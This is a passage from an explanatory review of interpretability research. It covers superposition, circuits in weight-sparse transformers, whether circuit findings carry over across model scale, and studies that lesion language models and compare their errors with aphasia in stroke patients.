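| 10% | 0.031 | 0.003 |

Sharing is better when $p$, the probability that a feature is active, is below 4/7, or about 57%. The gain from storing a second feature is roughly proportional to $p$, but the two features interfere only when both are active, which happens with probability $p^2$.

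Removing the direction of one of these features also affects others, as in the earlier example of three features in two dimensions. In the pentagon, it reduces the readings of all four other features, two of them by about 65%. With two opposite pairs, it removes the feature's partner completely, so a researcher who didn't know that the two features shared a dimension might conclude that they were one concept.

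This model shows that training can produce superposition and that sparsity encourages it. It does not establish whether the same happens in language models, because the researchers chose the features and how often they occur. The model also mostly stores features without computing anything from them, although another network in the study learned to calculate absolute values in superposition.

### Transformers with most weights at zero

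If features share neurons because dense weights allow it, a network with very few connections should keep them apart. To test this, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest entries in every weight matrix to zero after each training step. They tightened the limit gradually, until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. A neuron in such a model reads from and writes to only a few places in the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons is difficult.

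The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the right token on a typical example. The circuits were made up of single neurons, single channels inside attention heads, and single reads from or writes to the residual stream. Each of these units had a switch, and training adjusted the switches to lower both the task loss and the number of units left on. When a unit was off, its activation was fixed at its mean over the training data.

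At any given loss, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicted code equally well. The search shows that the circuits are sufficient when the rest of the model is mean-ablated. To test whether they are also necessary, Gao and colleagues ablated only the circuit, which severely impaired performance. This result also rules out a complete backup elsewhere in the model, which a search for the smallest circuit would have discarded.

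They also worked through three circuits by hand, taking about one researcher-day for each. The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. One neuron in the first layer detects any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The main parts of this circuit have only 41 connections to the rest of the network, so even someone who didn't know the task might be able to trace it.

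The second circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. One head averages an "open bracket" signal over all the tokens so far, and a later head detects a nested list when that average exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.15. Two open brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly closes both. The same two brackets in twenty tokens average only 0.1, so the model can be expected to close just one by mistake.

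Gao and colleagues predicted this failure from the circuit and found it in the full model. They could also cause the opposite mistake by putting an unmatched bracket in a comment before a simple list. A correct prediction about new inputs is better evidence than a faithfulness score, which covers only the inputs used to find the circuit. Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists. This suggests that they may use the same circuit, but many other ways of counting brackets would fail on long lists too.

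The third circuit tracks whether a variable called `current` holds a set or a string. One head copies the variable's name to the token where the code defines its value. When the name appears again, a later head uses the name to find that token and copies the value from it. Induction heads work in nearly the same way.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examined single weights in one of these coding models, in a sparse and a dense model trained on simple stories, and in Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model used as a control. A substantial fraction of the non-zero weights in the sparse models had an explanation that passed the paper's checks, far more than in the dense ones. The paper also reports that a large fraction of all the weights is explicable if the zeros, which are trivial to explain, are included. The figure for non-zero weights is the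 meaningful one, because in a model where 999 weights in 1,000 are zero, a large fraction of all the weights would be explicable even if nobody understood any of the non-zero ones.

A sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as a dense model of similar ability. For a model of fixed size, removing more weights makes the circuits smaller and the predictions worse. A larger model with the same number of non-zero weights has smaller circuits and makes better predictions, but Gao and colleagues haven't managed to keep the circuits readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. They don't expect sparse models ever to match the best dense ones. Some of the circuits, especially for harder tasks, still contain units that serve several purposes.

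They therefore also tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the sparse model together with "bridges", small networks that translate activations between the two models before each attention and MLP block. Training rewarded the sparse model if a run could switch between the models at a bridge and still produce the dense model's predictions.

Researchers gave a four-layer sparse model and a four-layer dense model a string that opened with a double quotation mark. They changed the sparse model's quote-type channel to resemble its value for a single quotation mark, then translated that change into the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply. A similar experiment on whether a line of code should end with a colon had a weaker effect.

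Gao and colleagues call these results preliminary. They steered the dense model but did not ablate the translated direction in it, so it is still unknown whether the model normally relies on that direction. The sparse model also learned to imitate the dense model's activations, which it could do while computing them differently.

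## What carries over from one system to another

Researchers mostly study small networks in order to learn about large ones. Carrying a finding across is an argument from analogy, and it rests on four premises:

1. The two systems show the same behaviour.
2. The same behaviour comes from the same mechanism.
3. The mechanism survives the differences in scale, data and training.
4. An ablation means the same thing in both systems.

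If these premises all hold, ablating the matching part of the large network should remove the behaviour there too. People who compare language models with brains rely on the same premises, although a language model differs from a brain much more than the two networks differ from each other.

Of these, the behaviour is the easiest to compare, but two behaviours with the same label can differ. Researchers use "in-context learning" for two different abilities, for example, and ablating induction heads affects them differently. GPT-2 small, the baseline in Han and colleagues' study, fails most reasoning problems, so it is a poor place to look for the mechanism of reasoning. Shared mistakes are better evidence than equal accuracy that two models work alike. For example, the sparse and dense models that Gao and colleagues trained on code both closed long lists wrongly.

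### One behaviour, several algorithms

Small transformers can learn different algorithms for modular addition. The network that Nanda and colleagues studied adds numbers modulo 113 by rotating around a circle. For *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Zhong, Liu and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add modulo 59. Some of these also used rotation, an algorithm the researchers call the Clock, while others that were just as accurate used a different algorithm, which they call the Pizza.

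Both algorithms place each number $a$ on a circle at the angle $\omega a$. The Clock multiplies sines and cosines to reach the angle $\omega(a+b)$. The Pizza averages the two points, which gives the midpoint of the line between them:

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(\cos\omega a + \cos\omega b) = \cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

The same holds for the sines. All pairs with the same answer have midpoints on one line through the centre, like a cut across a pizza, and the MLP block can work out the answer from the direction of that line. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on $a-b$. The logit for a candidate answer $c$ is roughly

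$$\text{Clock:}\quad \cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

$$\text{Pizza:}\quad \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{\omega(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(\omega(a+b-c))$$

In the earlier modulo 7 example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both give 2. The table shows how far each frequency puts the right answer ahead of the next-best one.

| Question | Clock, either frequency | Pizza, frequency 1 | Pizza, frequency 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 + 4 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
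| 6 + 3 | 0.38 | 0.08 | 0.34 |

Deleting a frequency harms both networks, but scoring each question separately would reveal that they work differently, which the average loss alone might not show. Without frequency 2, the Clock still has a lead of 0.38 on both questions, while the Pizza has almost none on 6 + 3.

Small design changes switched which algorithm the networks learned. Networks with fixed, uniform attention learned the Pizza, and as Zhong and colleagues gave ordinary learned attention more influence, the networks moved towards the Clock. Some networks ran both algorithms in parallel, and some used more complicated procedures.

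Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute that these are two algorithms. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, they studied all the neurons behind each learned representation as a group, and concluded that networks with uniform and with learned attention build equivalent representations and implement the same algorithm. So whether two networks share a mechanism depends partly on how finely one describes it. A coarse description may carry over best, but predicting which sums will fail after an ablation requires a fine one.

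A single network can also fit many descriptions. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a tiny network on XOR, the function that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and listed every possible explanation of it. They found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as about 536 different arrangements of logic gates. Starting from candidate algorithms and searching the network for them didn't identify a single explanation either, because more than one algorithm fitted, and the same algorithm fitted in several places.

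XOR has only four possible inputs, and a richer task would rule out more of these explanations, but a larger network also has far more candidates. This makes it hard to compare two networks, because if each has dozens of acceptable circuits, a determined search will probably find a pair that match. Méloux and colleagues suggest that a unique explanation may not be necessary if the available one lets researchers predict what the network will do and how to change it.

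### What survives a change of scale

The best evidence for transfer comes from *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024), which followed the circuits for a few simple tasks, including the Mary and John task and subject-verb agreement, through 300 billion tokens of training in Pythia models of 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Abilities, and the types of head behind them, appeared after similar amounts of training regardless of model size. Individual heads sometimes stopped performing a function and others took it over, but the overall algorithm stayed the same. The same algorithm could also recur in models of different sizes, although larger models tended to have larger circuits.

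The algorithm and the types of component carried over, but the particular heads didn't always keep their roles even within one model. A researcher who knows about name mover heads from GPT-2 small has good reason to look for them in a bigger model, but will have to locate them again and may find a different number. The test was also fairly easy, because the Pythia models share a design and were trained on the same text in the same order, so little besides scale varied.

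In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tested whether the methods themselves carry over to a larger model. They studied how Chinchilla, DeepMind's 70-billion-parameter model, picks the letter of the right answer in a multiple-choice question. Activation patching and the other standard tools worked, and the researchers narrowed the last stage of the computation to 45 attention heads and MLP blocks. Some of these heads attended to the right letter, apparently by representing its place in the list, such as "second item".

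This explanation held up on ordinary questions labelled A to D, but it accounted for only part of what the heads did when Lieberum and colleagues replaced the labels with random letters. If they had tested only the usual format, they might have thought they understood these heads.

The two studies are largely compatible. Tigges and colleagues showed that an algorithm found in a small model can recur in larger ones, and Lieberum and colleagues found it hard to fully explain a part of a large model. The amount of computing required has since become less of an obstacle, as Han and colleagues' ablations in a 123-billion-parameter model show. The hard part is still working out what a component does on inputs the researcher didn't think to try.

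### Whether researchers misread the early models

A finding can also fail to carry over because it was wrong about the small system. InceptionV1, an early image classifier, has a neuron that responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers took this and similar cases as evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neurons, which superposition would explain, and came to expect the same in language models.

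Nick Cammarata helped to build that case. In October 2026, while at the interpretability company Goodfire, he published an essay, *Neural Networks are Already Clean*, arguing that he and others had misread the evidence. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in his newsletter, thezvi. Cammarata now thinks the cat and car neuron detects a V shape. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and foxes' faces, and rounded shapes reduce its activation.

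When a neuron has several meanings, Cammarata attributes most of them to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron that has learned to detect one thing goes on to detect related things. One neuron detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another fired on words beginning with "pr", on encoded strings that decoded to "pr" words, and on some Bengali that translated to "pr" words.

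His figures come from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. A neuron's activation in this kind of model can be positive or negative, and each sign is called a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. He also went back to GPT-2 XL. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that he could interpret 1.7% of its 307,200 neurons in 2023, and now estimates that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning.

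The sample is large enough that the sampling error is only about four percentage points. The comparison with 2023 is much less reliable, because the tools changed and apparently so did the standard for counting a neuron as understood. Mowshowitz makes a similar point about the larger jump from 1.7% to 90%, which also compares two different models. He calls the work solid but in some ways overstated.

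IBTimes UK reports that Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay is too loose about what counts as a single meaning and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. He also doubts that readable neurons guarantee anything about the model. A neuron for pointed objects might mean something different when it fires with one for socks. Dean Ball, who is sympathetic, acknowledges in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata may be wrong, or right about the neurons but wrong about what follows from them. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and has promised a technical paper.

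Even if every figure is right, there is still superposition in the residual stream. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes neurons that have several meanings from networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. Each MLP block in Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons, which write to a residual stream of 5,120 dimensions. If most of those neurons have a concept of their own, the directions they write must overlap in the stream. Neurons with one meaning each would make it easier to choose what to ablate, but a concept's direction in the stream could still overlap with others.

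The audit also relies on reading what activates each neuron, which doesn't test what the neuron contributes. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 10 on one token in 10,000, always for its main concept, and 0.1 on one token in five, for no obvious reason. Someone who looks only at the strong activations will conclude that the neuron responds to a single concept. But the weak activations add up to twenty times as much as the strong ones, and ablating the neuron removes both. To find out how much the weak activity matters, one could zero a sample of audited neurons and check whether the damage falls mainly on text about each neuron's supposed concept.

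If the audit holds up, larger models may also be easier to interpret than smaller ones, contrary to the usual worry about scale. Cammarata says that larger models learn narrower neurons that are easier to recognise, in which case results from the early models were too pessimistic.

### Whether the damage is comparable

Even if the mechanism carries over, the same ablation can do different things in the two systems. Borobia and colleagues warn against comparing the size of the damage across their models for this reason. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, disabling an attention layer also removed that layer's MLP block, while in Falcon-H1-0.5B they could disable attention and leave the rest of the layer running.

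Larger models may also need a bigger lesion before symptoms appear. *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* mainly tested models of about 1 billion parameters, damaging one weight matrix in one layer at a time. Damage to attention blocks produced a different mixture of language errors from damage to MLP blocks. In a 7-billion-parameter model, ablating a single layer produced no detectable symptoms, but the difference returned when the researchers damaged several layers together. Zeroing a quarter of the weights in one of the MLP matrices in those layers left 41% of answers stuck in repetition, compared with 2% for one of the attention matrices. Repeating only the single-layer experiment would have suggested that the difference disappears with scale.

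Training also changes how strongly a given ablation affects a model. Fine-tuning the small models to follow instructions cut their symptoms by 81% but left the pattern of symptoms much the same, with a correlation of 0.857. Matching two systems by how much overall performance they lose is therefore safer than matching them by the number of parts removed.

Comparing an ablated network with a damaged brain requires accounting for recovery as well as the amount of damage. A stroke destroys tissue permanently, and the brain then adapts for months or years, often with the help of therapy. Most studies of language after a stroke test people long after the event. In this respect, a recovered patient is more like a network that was damaged and then retrained than like an ablated language model, which has had no chance to learn since the damage.

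### Language models and people with aphasia

Aphasia is the loss or impairment of language after brain damage, usually a stroke. Several groups damaged language models in 2026 and compared the errors with those of people with aphasia. The most widely reported study is by Fridriksson, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026), in *Stroke Lesions as a Rosetta Stone for Language Model Interpretability*. They drew on a database of 410 stroke survivors, of whom 214 had usable data for a picture-naming test and 184 for sentence completion. The study worked like this:

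1. From the patients, the researchers fitted a regression for each of 24 brain regions, predicting how much of the region the stroke had destroyed from the proportions of different errors a person made.
2. They added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time in LLaVA 1.6, a model of 13 billion parameters that accepts images, and gave it the same tests.
3. They fed the model's error proportions into the regressions, which returned a "predicted lesion", as if the model were a patient.
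4. They found the five patients with the most similar errors and compared their real lesions with the predicted one. As a baseline, they did the same with five patients chosen at random.

The matched patients' lesions were closer to the prediction than the random baseline in 67.1% of 1,987 naming conditions and 68.3% of 2,228 sentence conditions, where chance would give 50%. The tiny p-values for these figures were calculated as if the conditions were independent, although they all use one model and draw on the same patients. On average, matching raised the correlation by only 0.013 for naming and 0.071 for sentences.

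A more serious problem is that this result hardly depends on the language model. The regressions were fitted to predict lesions from errors in these same patients, so any set of error proportions that resembles some patients', even one typed in by hand, will tend to produce a predicted lesion that resembles those patients' real lesions. Fridriksson and colleagues write that the alignment "is not guaranteed by the method", but they don't report the obvious test, a control with invented error profiles. They do accept that the patients' data may explain one result, which is that conditions with many semantic errors led to predicted damage in different regions from conditions with many sound-based errors.

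The researchers also acknowledge that the study was limited to one model, two tasks, and English-speaking patients from a single centre. Two of the researchers own shares in companies that hold patents on the method. The study has since appeared in the journal *Patterns*. In Infosalus' *Así estudian los científicos el lenguaje de la IA*, Fridriksson says the study suggests a correspondence between patterns of failure, not between actual structures.

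The same laboratory has stronger evidence that a damaged model can make errors in the same proportions as a patient. Yang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns*, sorted answers to the naming test into seven categories. Someone shown a cat might give the right word, a semantic error ("dog"), a formal error similar only in sound ("mat"), a mixed error similar in both meaning and sound ("rat"), an unrelated word, a made-up word, or no name at all. The researchers ran LLaVA under 4,000 settings that varied the layer, the share of units and the amount of noise, each with 50 random seeds. For 79.5% of the 278 patients, at least one setting matched all seven proportions to within the variation people show when they take the test twice, and for 97.8%, at least one setting matched six or more.

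The damage multiplies each affected weight by 1 plus random noise with a standard deviation between 1.1 and 2.0, which is enough to reverse the sign of 18% to 31% of those weights. This changes weights rather than removing them, so it isn't ablation in the strict sense. Yang and colleagues also searched thousands of settings for matches, though their simulated baselines suggest that the matches aren't just luck with separate categories. Restricting the noise to the units most involved in naming changed the share of good matches by only about one percentage point. They take this as reassurance that their results don't depend on the choice of units, but it also means that a good match gives little information about which units are responsible for naming.

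A model can match a patient's proportions of errors without failing on the same pictures. In *Where Language Models Fail Like Aphasic Patients*, Yang, Newman-Norlund and colleagues (2026) tested whether the failures fall on the same pictures, using 88 patients and 175 pictures. They predicted from LLaVA's design that errors of meaning would fall on the same pictures in the model and the patients, but that errors that depend on sound would not. LLaVA chooses among words by meaning and context, but it builds its answers from tokens and has no stage that assembles sounds.

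The results roughly matched the prediction. Six of the eight categories in this study had correlations of 0.32 to 0.50 between model and patients. The correlations for the other two, formal errors (0.110) and made-up words unlike the target (0.084), were not statistically significant. The prediction was somewhat less bold than it looks, because the earlier study had already found few formal errors in the model, and the researchers had left two of the six matching categories open in advance. Some of the agreement may also arise because some pictures are hard to name for anyone, or for any system trained on human language. Still, this comparison is more informative than a search for the best match, because it could have failed and the researchers predicted where the likeness should stop.

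*Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* reached a less favourable conclusion using a different method. It scored whatever each lesion produced, 112,426 outputs in all, and compared them with 6,000 texts from AphasiaBank, a collection of recorded speech. A sixth of those texts came from people without aphasia. Another language model marked the same list of symptoms in both the outputs and the texts.

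| Symptom | AphasiaBank texts | Lesioned language models |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning unclear | 45.2% | 14.4% |
| Trouble finding words | 22.2% | 0.3% |
| Empty speech | 14.1% | 0.2% |
| Stuck in repetition | 10.9% | 43.4% |
| Off topic | 31.6% | 39.4% |

The symptoms also combined differently. In a subset marked by speech therapists, 50 of 306 human texts fitted a classical type of aphasia, but none of the 255 texts from language models did. The researchers caution that always choosing the most likely next token can exaggerate repetition, and that details for individual symptoms depend on the scoring model.

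These results are compatible with the successful matches. The naming test asks for a one-word answer, which can't wander off topic or repeat itself for a paragraph, so the test leaves out the errors that most separate models from people. Yang and colleagues also looked for the settings that matched a patient, while *Artificial Aphasias* counted every lesion. When *Artificial Aphasias* did search for lesions that resembled certain types of aphasia, it found some that were a closer match.

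Whether ablation makes a language model reproduce a human impairment depends heavily on the search for parts to remove. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) trained a classifier to tell the speech of people with different types of aphasia from healthy speech and from "model scrambles", such as loops and stray brackets. The researchers then used it to choose which attention heads to ablate. This method reached its target in 38 of 42 combinations of model, task and target, while an earlier method that judged outputs by their similarity to patients' speech did so in two. Experts agreed with the classifier about 90% of the lesioned models' answers, so the likeness is reasonably well supported. But the search kept only those sets of heads whose removal gave the wanted result, and the heads for different types of aphasia overlapped considerably. The study explicitly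 doesn't assume that these heads correspond to brain regions.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Component-Level Lesioning of Language Models Reveals Clinically Aligned Aphasia Phenotypes*, instead chose their targets by fine-tuning models on speech from people with two types of aphasia and ranking the models' units by how much each contributed to that training. Ablating the top-ranked units in the original models lowered scores on a text-only version of a clinical test more systematically than ablating the same number at random. This control is useful, but it matches the number of units and not their general importance. Ablating units that matter a lot for any training on language would probably also do more damage than ablating random ones.

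None of this shows that a language model is organised like a brain, because even an office filing system could produce a similar pattern of errors. Suppose a clerk keeps one card for each word, sorted by subject. If he is tired and pulls the card next to the right one, he will say "dog" for "cat". With worse eyesight he will pull cards from further away, and in the dark he won't answer at all. As the damage grows, his errors go from related words to unrelated words to no response, much as a patient's might. This pattern shows that his system keeps words with related meanings close together, but it doesn't show how anyone else finds a word.

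Language models learn from human writing, so related words are probably close alternatives for them too. Damage to many different mechanisms would then produce semantic errors. The scarcity of sound-based errors is more informative because it points to something that people have and these models lack. *Artificial Aphasias* similarly concludes from its own mismatches that the symptoms of aphasia depend on how a system learns and processes language, rather than following from any disruption of language.

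### Checks that would strengthen an analogy

The easiest check is to run the same comparison on a system that should fail it. For the brain studies, that could be a set of invented error profiles, or the filing clerk written as a short program. If these match the patients as well as the language model does, the language model's match is not evidence about the model. For two networks, the control could be a network that performs the same task by a different, known algorithm, as with the Clock and the Pizza.

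Fridriksson and colleagues propose working in the other direction, by taking patients' error profiles and finding which damage to the model reproduces each one. If patients with semantic problems always matched damage to the middle layers, and patients with sound-based problems matched damage elsewhere, that would show more than a similarity between totals. The result would still need the control with invented profiles, and preferably a test on patients left out of the search.

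Researchers can do better when both systems are networks, because they can ablate both. Elhage and colleagues' standard for their toy models was whether the predictions agree with what people observe in real networks. A good prediction specifies, before anyone ablates the large model, which part to remove, which inputs the model should then do worse on, and which inputs should be unaffected. For example, the account of induction heads in two-layer models predicts that, in a large model, ablating the earlier heads that record the previous token should stop the intact induction heads from finding the right place in a repeated sequence of random tokens. Ablating other early heads should not have this effect, even if it harms performance on ordinary text just as much. If self-repair hides the effect, that is also useful to know, because the small model may have had no backups. Ablating the direction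 that Gao and colleagues translated from their sparse model into a dense one would be a similar test.

A similar comparison has already been made for addition. In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) looked in GPT-2 XL for the kind of waves that Nanda and colleagues had found in their one-layer network. After fine-tuning on ordinary addition, the model did use them. Its MLP blocks relied mainly on slow waves to approximate the size of the answer, and its attention blocks relied mainly on fast waves to determine details such as whether the answer was odd or even. The researchers confirmed these roles by filtering the waves out of each kind of block. When they trained the same kind of model on addition from scratch, without first training it on text, it used only the slow waves and was less accurate.
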